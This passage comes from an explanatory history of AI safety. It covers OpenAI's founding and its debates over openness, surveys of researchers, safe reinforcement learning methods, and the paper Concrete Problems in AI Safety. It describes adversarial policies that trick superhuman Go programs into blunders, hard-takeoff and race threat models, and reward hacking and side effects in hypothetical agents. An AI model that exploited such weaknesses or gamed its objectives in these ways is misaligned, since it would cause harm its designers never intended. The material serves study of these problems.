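Sceptics replied that Go is unusually well suited to these methods. Its rules are exact, every position is fully visible, and each game ends with a clear result. A program can simulate as many games as its computing power allows, and a disastrous move does no harm. By one estimate AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played perhaps 50,000 in his life. A household robot or a medical adviser has no perfect simulator to practise in, and nobody can define success for it so exactly.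 The objection was sound, but it concerned how soon the methods would spread to other tasks and gave no reason to think that they never would.

A second argument against treating the progress as surprising was that it had followed computing power. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years.

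In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's Silver and Hassabis (2017) instead credited the new algorithm with most of the improvement. Silver also told the news agency AFP that algorithms mattered much more than data or computation, as Smithsonian Magazine reported in *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. AlphaGo Zero played on four TPUs, while the version that beat Lee used 48. But AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* estimated that the computation to train it cost roughly $10 million to $30 million. The better algorithm mattered partly because it could turn so much computation into skill. By contrast, OpenAI's figures imply that the Atari agent needed only about a two-hundredth of the computation that AlexNet did, so hardware cannot explain the Atari result.

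Some of the progress was predictable. In May 2016 the policy researcher Miles Brundage extended a graph of Atari results and forecast that the median score would reach 190–250% of the human level by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers that autumn reported scores near the bottom and top of his range. But steep progress can be alarming even when it is predictable. OpenAI argued that the mere possibility of rapid growth in capabilities made it critical to start safety work immediately.

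The Go programs also had a weakness that was not apparent from their match results. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, a leading Go program that had learned by self-play. The attacking programs did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders. The same attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to carry it out unaided. Adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training did not remove the underlying weakness. Self-play had apparently produced a player that was superhuman in the positions it normally met but could fail badly in others, even in a game with fully specified rules and almost unlimited practice.

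### The survey of machine-learning researchers

The best evidence of what the wider field expected is a survey by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They invited 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey ran in May and June 2016, after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, so it cannot show whether the match changed anyone's mind. Müller and Bostrom ran an earlier survey in 2012 and 2013, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), but they asked about an easier milestone, a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

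The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would surpass people at every task within 45 years, or by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. The answers depended heavily on the wording. When researchers were asked about automating every occupation, a logically similar question, the forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74.

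The median respondent gave a 5% chance that such machines would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction. Respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% thought the problem he described was at least moderately important, but 63% thought work on it was less valuable at the time than work on other problems in the field, and only 8% thought it was more valuable. Still, 48% wanted society to give more priority to reducing the risks of AI, and 12% wanted less.

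The survey's forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check. Respondents expected a program to outperform professional testers at all Atari games in about nine years. A single method succeeded at 57 of the games in 2020, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Respondents gave StarCraft II six years, and AlphaStar came close in three. They expected it to take almost 18 years for a program to beat the best Go players after playing only as many games as a person does, so they did not think AlphaGo had settled how efficiently machines could learn.

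Later surveys suggest that the game-playing systems did little to change the field's long-range forecasts. When Grace and others repeated their 2016 survey in 2022, after AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, 2,778 researchers put the date at 2047.

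AI has since reached some of the original milestones decades earlier than forecast. Respondents in 2016 did not expect AI to produce publishable mathematical research routinely and on its own until about 2059, but by late 2026 AI systems had proved several famous conjectures. The same respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by early 2022, but no robot could do so by then.

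## Why was OpenAI founded as an open nonprofit, and was openness a safety measure?

In 2015, the founders of OpenAI were planning a laboratory in California to compete with Google's DeepMind. They feared that a single company would control the first AGI, and they expected that company to be Google. They set up a nonprofit and promised to share its work with everyone. Their emails, many of which became public through a lawsuit, show that they meant less by "open" than their public statements suggested.

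### From Altman's email to the announcement

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while its staff would earn start-up-style rewards if it succeeded. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails, a newsletter that reprints court documents, published the exchange in *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

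Musk testified in 2026 that OpenAI grew out of a quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital forms of life (Fortune, 2026). Musk was suing OpenAI at the time and had reason to present himself as humanity's defender. But Altman's email confirms that the wish to get ahead of Google was there from the start.

In June Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". A board of five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two others as its members. They would keep discussing which work to release as open source, meaning code that anyone may use and change, and which to hold back. Musk answered "Agree on all" about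 two months before DeepMind's ethics board held its fruitless meeting at SpaceX, so that meeting cannot have prompted the project.

On 20 November Altman proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might endanger humanity, and that the researchers' contracts refer to this rule. As he described it, the rule covered releasing a dangerous system but not deciding to build one. Musk's reply did not address the rule. He wanted the laboratory to be independent of Y Combinator, and he thought an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would give the staff clearer incentives. It is unclear whether the rule was included in the final bylaws.

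OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company with no duty to earn money for investors. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion, to avoid looking hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts Musk's share at $38 million.

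The nonprofit mission also helped with hiring. Musk told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract the best researchers. On launch day Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary by $100,000. Altman reported that the staff felt they, unlike DeepMind, were doing the right thing.

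### Many AIs or one

Musk and Altman made their safety argument in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?*. Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, especially if each acted as an extension of some person's will. Levy asked whether this would also empower a villain, "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and together restrain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He said a single AI far stronger than everything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

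This argument is mainly about power. It assumes that people can control the AIs they own, that no AI gets far ahead of the others, and that defending against a hostile AI is not much harder than attacking with one. Altman also told Levy that any work OpenAI did would be available to everyone, although three weeks earlier he had proposed a board veto on dangerous releases.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied on 17 December. He thought the founders had skipped the harder problem. If Dr. Evil could really use a superintelligent AI, he wrote, that would be good news, because it would mean somebody had learned to control one. He asked readers to imagine instead a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants only to finish first. Dr. Amoral will win any fair race, because testing takes time. The best hope is that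 the most talented researchers see the danger and join Dr. Good, which would give him a lead he could use for testing. But if Dr. Good publishes his discoveries, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on while Dr. Good is still testing.

The argument depends on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond any human within weeks or months, and on safe AI being harder to build than unsafe AI. Alexander granted that if progress is slow and control is easy, openness makes sense, because many groups will have similar AIs and time to correct them. But he thought fast progress and difficult control were likely enough to make openness a bad bet. The worst he expected from closed development was that a rich company or a few rich people would gain an unfair advantage, which he considered far less serious than human extinction.

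His case for a hard takeoff rested largely on evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, and only tens of thousands more to get to nuclear weapons. He concluded that once the basic design exists, a larger brain may be nearly all that is needed. The comparison suggests that small differences in brains can have enormous effects. It is weaker evidence about speed, because people spent most of those tens of thousands of years accumulating knowledge, and it doesn't imply that engineers would cover the same ground in a month. The second premise had better support, because even well-tested programs such as Google Maps sometimes do absurd things their makers never intended. Dr. Amoral would still be dangerous in a slow takeoff, but others would have a chance to notice his mistakes and respond.

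### Hassabis's email and Sutskever's answer

On 2 January 2016 Hassabis sent Musk a link to Alexander's post. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" for the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Hassabis had a competitive reason to oppose openness, since it helped OpenAI recruit the researchers he wanted. But DeepMind could use anything OpenAI published, so he also had something to lose if Musk took his advice.

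Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, the co-author of AlexNet who had left Google to lead OpenAI's research, answered the same day. He summarised Alexander's argument without disputing it, and wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the exchange with Hassabis's name, which earlier court copies had blacked out.

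In his answer, Sutskever distinguished between sharing the benefits of AI and publishing research, which the launch publicity had treated as one kind of openness. The founders regarded sharing the benefits as a safety measure because it was supposed to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Publishing research was useful for hiring, and they expected to stop when it became dangerous. In March 2016 Brockman sent Musk a similar answer that he planned to give *Wired*, saying that giving away research was best for now but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

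### Which kinds of openness did Bostrom favour?

In a 2017 journal article, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom distinguished the control problem, which is how to make an AI do what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get whoever controls it to use it for the common good. He then asked how sharing different things would affect each problem.

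| What a laboratory might share | Bostrom's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Favours | Outsiders may see dangers that insiders overlook |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally favours | Rivals who trust one another have less reason to rush |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare, but competitors may race harder |
| Science and code, long before advanced AI | Mostly favours | The knowledge would probably spread anyway |
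| Science and code, close to advanced AI | Doubts | The leading developer loses time it may need for safety |

His main worry was about the final stage of development. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in their computers and data, so more of them will be close to the front. If making a finished system safe takes another six months, a developer eight months ahead of its rivals can do the work and still be first. If openness has cut that lead to two months, the developer must skip the work or let someone else win, and with many rivals at least one is likely to skip it. Safety measures might also make a system slower, and only a developer with a long lead could run a safe AI at a hundredth of the speed for a while and stay ahead.

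Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he doubted that many AIs would keep one another under control. Laboratories that share code may build systems with the same flaw, so the AIs meant to contain a failure could fail in the same way. Even different AIs might not protect people. He pointed out that competition among early humans did not protect the other human-like species that lived alongside them.

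Openness may also fail to weaken the largest companies, because free algorithms are most useful to whoever has the most computers to run them on. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, made this point to Musk in January 2018. He wrote that if OpenAI could not match Google's resources, its open research might be helping Google for free, because Google could copy any advance and use it on a larger scale.

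Sutskever's plan to publish early and stop later was close to what Bostrom thought might work best. But Bostrom noticed that if a laboratory can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness does not commit it to sharing advanced AI. Rivals and the public then have little reason to believe that it will, which weakens the main argument for openness, that it would prevent a monopoly. To make the promise credible, OpenAI would have needed another commitment that it could not easily abandon.

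### The Charter and GPT-2

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and said that such systems should benefit all of humanity. It said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and to make sharing research on safety, policy and standards more important. Bostrom had separated safety research from other research in nearly the same way.

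The Charter also included a promise that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise would reduce the pressure to skip safety work to win the race, but OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival qualified, and outsiders could not enforce the promise.

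OpenAI first held back a major model ten months later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a neural network that continues a passage of text by predicting what comes next. The full model had 1.5 billion weights, but OpenAI released a version less than a tenth of that size, saying people might use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Some researchers complained that the warning was hype and that they could not check claims about a model they did not have. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

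By then two graduates of Brown University had already built and released a copy, so the delay kept such a model from the public for a few months at most. Nobody can tell whether the delay prevented any abuse or whether GPT-2 was too weak to be worth abusing. But the decision showed that OpenAI's thinking had changed. It cited the danger Levy had raised in his question about Dr. Evil, that someone would use AI to do harm. In 2015 Altman had answered that question by saying that wide access would protect people.

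OpenAI kept later models closed for longer. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details of the model's size, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Because a company can benefit commercially from such caution, the safety reason is hard for outsiders to assess.

### Money and control

OpenAI gave up the pure nonprofit form because of the cost of computers. Its work on the video game Dota 2 in 2017 convinced its leaders that they would need far more computation than they had planned. In a timeline of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI quotes Sutskever's estimate from that July that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Even a small part of that was more than donors had given.

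The founders discussed a for-profit company that autumn. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him and Altman that this could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, which he feared Hassabis might create, and said it would be a mistake to choose a structure that let Musk become the dictator. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, because they did not understand why he so wanted to be chief executive. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, according to the copy in Internal Tech Emails. He left the board in February 2018, after suggesting that OpenAI merge with Tesla.

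In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to the Charter. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the interests of investors conflicted with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

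These rules gave the board more formal power than DeepMind's founders ever got from Google. But the cap would limit investors' returns only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable. Until then, investors had the usual reasons to want products and growth, and OpenAI needed them to keep paying for computers. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped-profit structure with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The nonprofit received 26% of the new company and Microsoft 27%.

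### What the 2026 trial decided

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit he had helped fund. The case reached a jury in Oakland, California, in April 2026. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

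The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). They did not decide whether the founders' messages had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unfairly. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The judge had also ruled that AI's danger to human survival was outside the trial's scope, so even a verdict on the merits would not have settled whether OpenAI's choices made AI safer.

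The emails give little support to the charge that OpenAI betrayed a promise to its founders to always publish its science, since Sutskever said otherwise within a month of the launch and Musk agreed. Whether it betrayed its promise to remain a nonprofit is harder to judge. OpenAI used that promise to raise money and hire people, and in September 2017 Musk told the others to continue as a nonprofit or leave. Yet before the launch he had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it, and he was willing to accept a for-profit OpenAI if he controlled it.

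After the verdict, both sides turned to a possible second phase of the trial, on Musk's antitrust claims. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the first phase had not made those claims any easier to prove, because so many witnesses had described intense competition among AI companies. Their testimony described something closer to the race that Bostrom feared than to the monopoly the founders had wanted to prevent.

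## What had mainstream researchers already done on safe reinforcement learning?

Computer scientists and engineers had spent years trying to make learning agents safe before OpenAI and DeepMind hired researchers to do so. Most of this earlier work had practical aims, such as preventing software from deleting the wrong files, aircraft from colliding, and helicopters from crashing while learning to hover.

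### A planner that can refuse an order

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. Weld and Etzioni imagined a software agent that is told to bring disk usage below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. Their agent was a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, and they gave it two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule forbids a change, such as deleting a file that has no backup on tape. A "restore" rule requires the agent to undo a change when it has finished, for example by recompressing a file after reading it. The user's orders take priority over restore rules but not over dont-disturb rules.

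Before adding an action to its plan, the planner checks the action's effects against every dont-disturb rule. If deleting a file would break a rule, the planner can add an earlier step that copies the file to tape. If it can't find a fix like this, it looks for another way to free the space, and if there is none, it should refuse the order. The check is quick, but Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent has complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world and that every action has a predictable result. A learning agent starts without that information and has to act to get it.

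### Proving that advice to pilots is safe

Aviation shows how much engineers can do when the danger is easy to define. After a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration began work in the 1970s on a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from a table that engineers compute using a Markov decision process, the mathematical model behind RL, which gives the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The model assigns a large penalty to a near-collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It also assigns a small penalty to each alert, because pilots would not accept constant interruptions.

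A table that scores well on average can still give bad advice in some situations. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) looked for such situations in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*. The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to verify directly. So they worked out the positions and speeds from which each piece of advice, if followed, prevents every near-collision, and they proved this with a computer-checked proof. They compared these results with the advice in the table and found conflicts. The proof holds only if the other aircraft keeps a constant vertical speed and the pilot responds within a few seconds.

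Proofs become harder when a neural network replaces the table. Genin, Papusha and colleagues reported in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* that researchers had verified about 50 properties of the networks in a related system, ACAS Xu. One was that the network gives no alert when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Such properties cover single decisions, but a collision may result from several in a row.

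### Limits on damage and the price of breaking them

ACAS X combines collisions and alerts in one score. Constrained RL keeps the danger separate from the reward and sets a limit on it. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. In this framework each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

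Here J is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and d is the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot must keep its expected damage at or below 2. It has a fast policy that earns 10 with expected damage of 3, and a slow policy that earns 6 with expected damage of 1. If the robot tosses a fair coin before each trip to choose between them, it earns 8 on average with expected damage of exactly 2, which is the most it can earn within the limit using these policies.

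Algorithms often find such solutions by multiplying the damage by a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracting the result from the reward. With a weight of 2, the fast policy scores 10 − 2 × 3 = 4 and the slow one scores 6 − 2 × 1 = 4, so the robot could choose either. With a weight of 1.9, it always chooses the fast policy and breaks the limit, while with 2.1 it always chooses the slow one and earns less reward than it could within the limit. A designer who guessed the weight would probably get one of these results.

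The algorithm can instead adjust the penalty on damage as it learns, raising it when damage is above the limit and lowering it when damage is below. If the penalty starts at 1.5 and changes by 0.2 times the difference between the damage and the limit, it rises to 1.7, 1.9 and 2.1, then alternates between 1.9 and 2.1. The robot then alternates between the two policies and meets the limit on average, but it breaks the limit several times before the penalty is high enough. Even after that, every fast trip has expected damage above the limit.

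### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

By 2015 researchers had developed enough methods for safe reinforcement learning to need a classification. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), García and Fernández divided them into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores.

An agent can optimise its worst case instead of its average. In an example the survey takes from Matthias Heger, one policy earns 311 on average but may earn only 44, while another always earns 310. An ordinary agent chooses the first, and a worst-case agent chooses the second, giving up one point on average to avoid the risk. But a worst-case agent will also give up almost everything to avoid a disaster that may never happen. When Chris Gaskett tested such a method in a simulated world with a cliff, he found its extreme pessimism more harmful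 than helpful.

Other methods penalise variance, the spread of possible results. But variance counts unexpectedly good results as heavily as bad ones, and it can understate the danger of a rare catastrophe. Constraints avoid these problems if the designer limits the right quantity, though García and Fernández warned that the right threshold is hard to find.

Changing the goal may not protect the agent while it is still learning. One method minimises the probability of ending in an error state, such as a crashed helicopter, but it has to visit error states repeatedly to estimate that probability. García and Fernández argued that an agent in a dangerous environment needs some outside knowledge, because an agent that explores at random can label a state as bad only after entering it.

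Demonstrations are one source of that knowledge. Pieter Abbeel and colleagues recorded an expert flying a model helicopter, used the recordings to learn how the helicopter responds to its controls, and computed a policy from what they had learned. The policy could outperform the expert, but it had no guidance in situations the expert had never demonstrated.

A teacher who is present during training can help the agent with new situations. In García and Fernández's *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, the agent starts from a safe but mediocre policy and tries small variations. It stores the states it has visited safely, and when its current state is too far from all of them, it does what the teacher would do. García and Fernández tested the method on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business. The teacher's help could still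 come too late, so in later work they made the agent more likely to follow the teacher the further the agent moved from familiar states.

### Can the agent get home?

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a definition of safety that does not require a list of dangers. Most exploration algorithms were guaranteed to learn efficiently on the assumption that an agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which is false for a helicopter that can crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore required the agent to remain able to return to where it had been.

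In their definition, someone may recall the agent at a random moment. An exploration policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy that would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ:

P(agent gets home after the recall) ≥ δ

The probability takes into account the agent's uncertainty about its environment. Suppose the agent knows that either the upper or the lower road leads home, and that taking the wrong one would be fatal. A way home exists, but the agent has only an even chance of choosing it. The definition therefore requires a single return policy that works well enough across all the environments the agent considers possible.

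Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. They replaced the safety condition with a stricter one that a computer can check quickly. The resulting policy always meets the chosen safety level, but the agent may reject some safe exploration.

They tested the method in a simulation of a rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, using real terrain data. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. An ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, having reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units. The safe explorer reduced it by 7,680 units with δ at 0.98 and by 35,975 with δ at 0.70. It learned more than the ordinary explorer because it avoided getting trapped, but the more cautious setting of 0.98 restricted where it could explore.

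Reversibility is a poor definition of safety for many other tasks. As OpenAI researchers later objected, it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. It also allows an agent to harm others as long as the agent can return to where it started.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Most of these methods worked with small tables of states or simple models. Achiam, Held and colleagues brought constraints to deep RL in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). They cited Moldovan and Abbeel's paper and the 2016 agenda on AI safety as reasons to study safe exploration. Their algorithm, CPO, changes the policy in small steps. At each step it uses recent experience to predict how a change would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit. If the policy is already over the limit and no small change would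 fix this, CPO ignores reward and reduces the cost.

Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one exact step can exceed the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2s) × γε / (1 − γ)²

Here s is the maximum size of a step, γ is the discount on later costs, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. The bound can be very loose. If γ is 0.99 and s is 0.01, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by up to 1,400 times ε. The practical algorithm only approximates the exact step, so the evidence for it came mainly from experiments.

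In one simulated task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower area. In another, a robot collected apples and had to avoid bombs. CPO kept unsafe behavior close to the allowed limit in every experiment. A method that adjusted the penalty for unsafe behavior during training usually met the limit by the end but sometimes exceeded it by a lot along the way. For example, a four-legged robot did little that was unsafe until it learned to run, and then its unsafe behavior increased faster than the penalty did. Fixed penalties did worse. With a penalty of 1, the same robot ignored the constraint, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

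### Safety Gym

In November 2019 OpenAI released a larger set of tests, Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box while avoiding dangers such as forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The hardest of the three robots to control is a four-legged one called Doggo. The 18 environments with constraints change their layout in every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route. Agents were allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode.

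Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two standard deep RL algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and with versions of both that used an adjustable penalty. The table gives the averages over all 18 environments, relative to ordinary PPO.

| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit after training | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with adjustable price | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
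| TRPO with adjustable price | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The penalty-based methods mostly stayed within the limit. CPO earned more reward but broke the limit in almost every environment. This contradicted the 2017 result, although Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. Ray and colleagues inferred that the new environments were harder and that CPO's approximations failed in them. They ran each experiment only three times and tuned the algorithms by hand, so small differences mean little, but CPO's failure was large and consistent.

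Training agents to be safe also reduced their reward. With an adjustable penalty for unsafe events, the Doggo robot earned at most about 5% of the reward it earned with ordinary PPO. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) described the hope that a self-driving car could learn to avoid accidents without having any. The tested methods were far from achieving this, because they had to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them. Even an agent that stayed exactly at the limit throughout 10 million steps of training would take 250,000 unsafe steps.

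### Safe reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gu, Yang and colleagues still considered research on safe RL algorithms to be at an early stage, although safe control has a long history in engineering. Safe RL has since become a regular part of the field. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a chapter on it that covers constraints, prices, constrained policy optimization (CPO), "shields" that block dangerous actions, and when not to use constrained RL.

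Researchers continue to publish new algorithms. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *CSPO* (2026) both cite CPO, Safety Gym and its successor, Safety Gymnasium. Other work addresses weaknesses of the older methods. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) draws on research on limiting the chance or severity of bad outcomes instead of the average cost, and *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) aims to eliminate unsafe exploration.

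### Who writes down the danger?

Nearly all these researchers assumed that the designer could say in advance what counts as dangerous. Someone had to tell the planner that files without backups matter, or decide how close two aircraft may come. Moldovan and Abbeel did not need a list of dangers, but they assumed that a safe agent is one that can return to where it started. These assumptions are reasonable for aircraft and rovers. But Ray and colleagues also wanted agents that do not mislead people about medical emergencies or show them psychologically harmful content, and nobody can define those harms as precisely as a distance of 100 feet.

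Alignment researchers objected that a designer who cannot write a reward function that captures everything people want may also fail to write a cost function that captures everything they want to avoid. An agent that crashes because it does not know what its controls do will crash less as it learns, but an agent that understands the world better can also find more ways to do harm that the cost function does not count. Soares and colleagues had made a similar argument in 2015 about penalties for deception.

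Ray and colleagues replied that methods for learning rewards from human judgments could learn costs too. They also conjectured that prohibitions would transfer between tasks more easily than goals. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another, but a robot should avoid hitting people whatever it is building. The conjecture is plausible for physical harm. They recommended using Safety Gym to study whether agents can learn safety requirements from human data, but their own experiments used only costs that the designers had written.

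## What did the paper Concrete Problems in AI Safety propose?

In June 2016 six machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a list of safety problems that they thought the field could start testing at once. Until then, worries about badly chosen goals had come mostly from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The paper combined these worries with engineers' work on safe exploration.

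### The authors and their definition of an accident

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group, wrote the paper with John Schulman of OpenAI, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford. Amodei, who moved to OpenAI that summer, explained why he wrote it in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He had worked on speech recognisers that did very well on unaccented American voices in a quiet room and terribly on accented or noisy speech. At Google he had seen photo software label Black people as gorillas. He found some research on such failures, but people working on different kinds had little contact with each other.

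Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as unintended and unexpected harm caused by the poor design of an AI system. The designer has a task in mind, but perhaps only vaguely. They sorted accidents into three groups by what had gone wrong in the design: the designer wrote down the wrong objective, the designer knew the right objective but found it impractical to check often, or the objective was right but the system learned from too little data or the wrong data. They placed five problems in these groups and illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

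### The wrong objective: side effects and reward hacking

If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will knock over a vase in its path whenever that is slightly quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else in the room. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on side effects that would work across many tasks.

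The simplest version measures how far the room has moved from its starting state and subtracts that distance from the reward. But if an office worker moves a chair, the robot can increase its reward by putting it back. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so the robot loses no reward when the worker moves the chair. This works only if doing nothing is harmless, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

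Concrete Problems in AI Safety also considered penalising an agent's power over its surroundings, using an existing measure called empowerment. This measures, in bits, how precisely the agent's choices can determine what happens next. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit despite its large effect, because the agent has just two choices, to press it or not. The penalty could also lead a robot to smash a vase to remove its option of smashing it later.

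"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a first experiment in a toy world, where an agent has to move a block past many vases that the reward function does not mention. The vases would change places in every episode so that the agent could not memorise a route. An agent that learned to avoid them would then face entirely new tasks.

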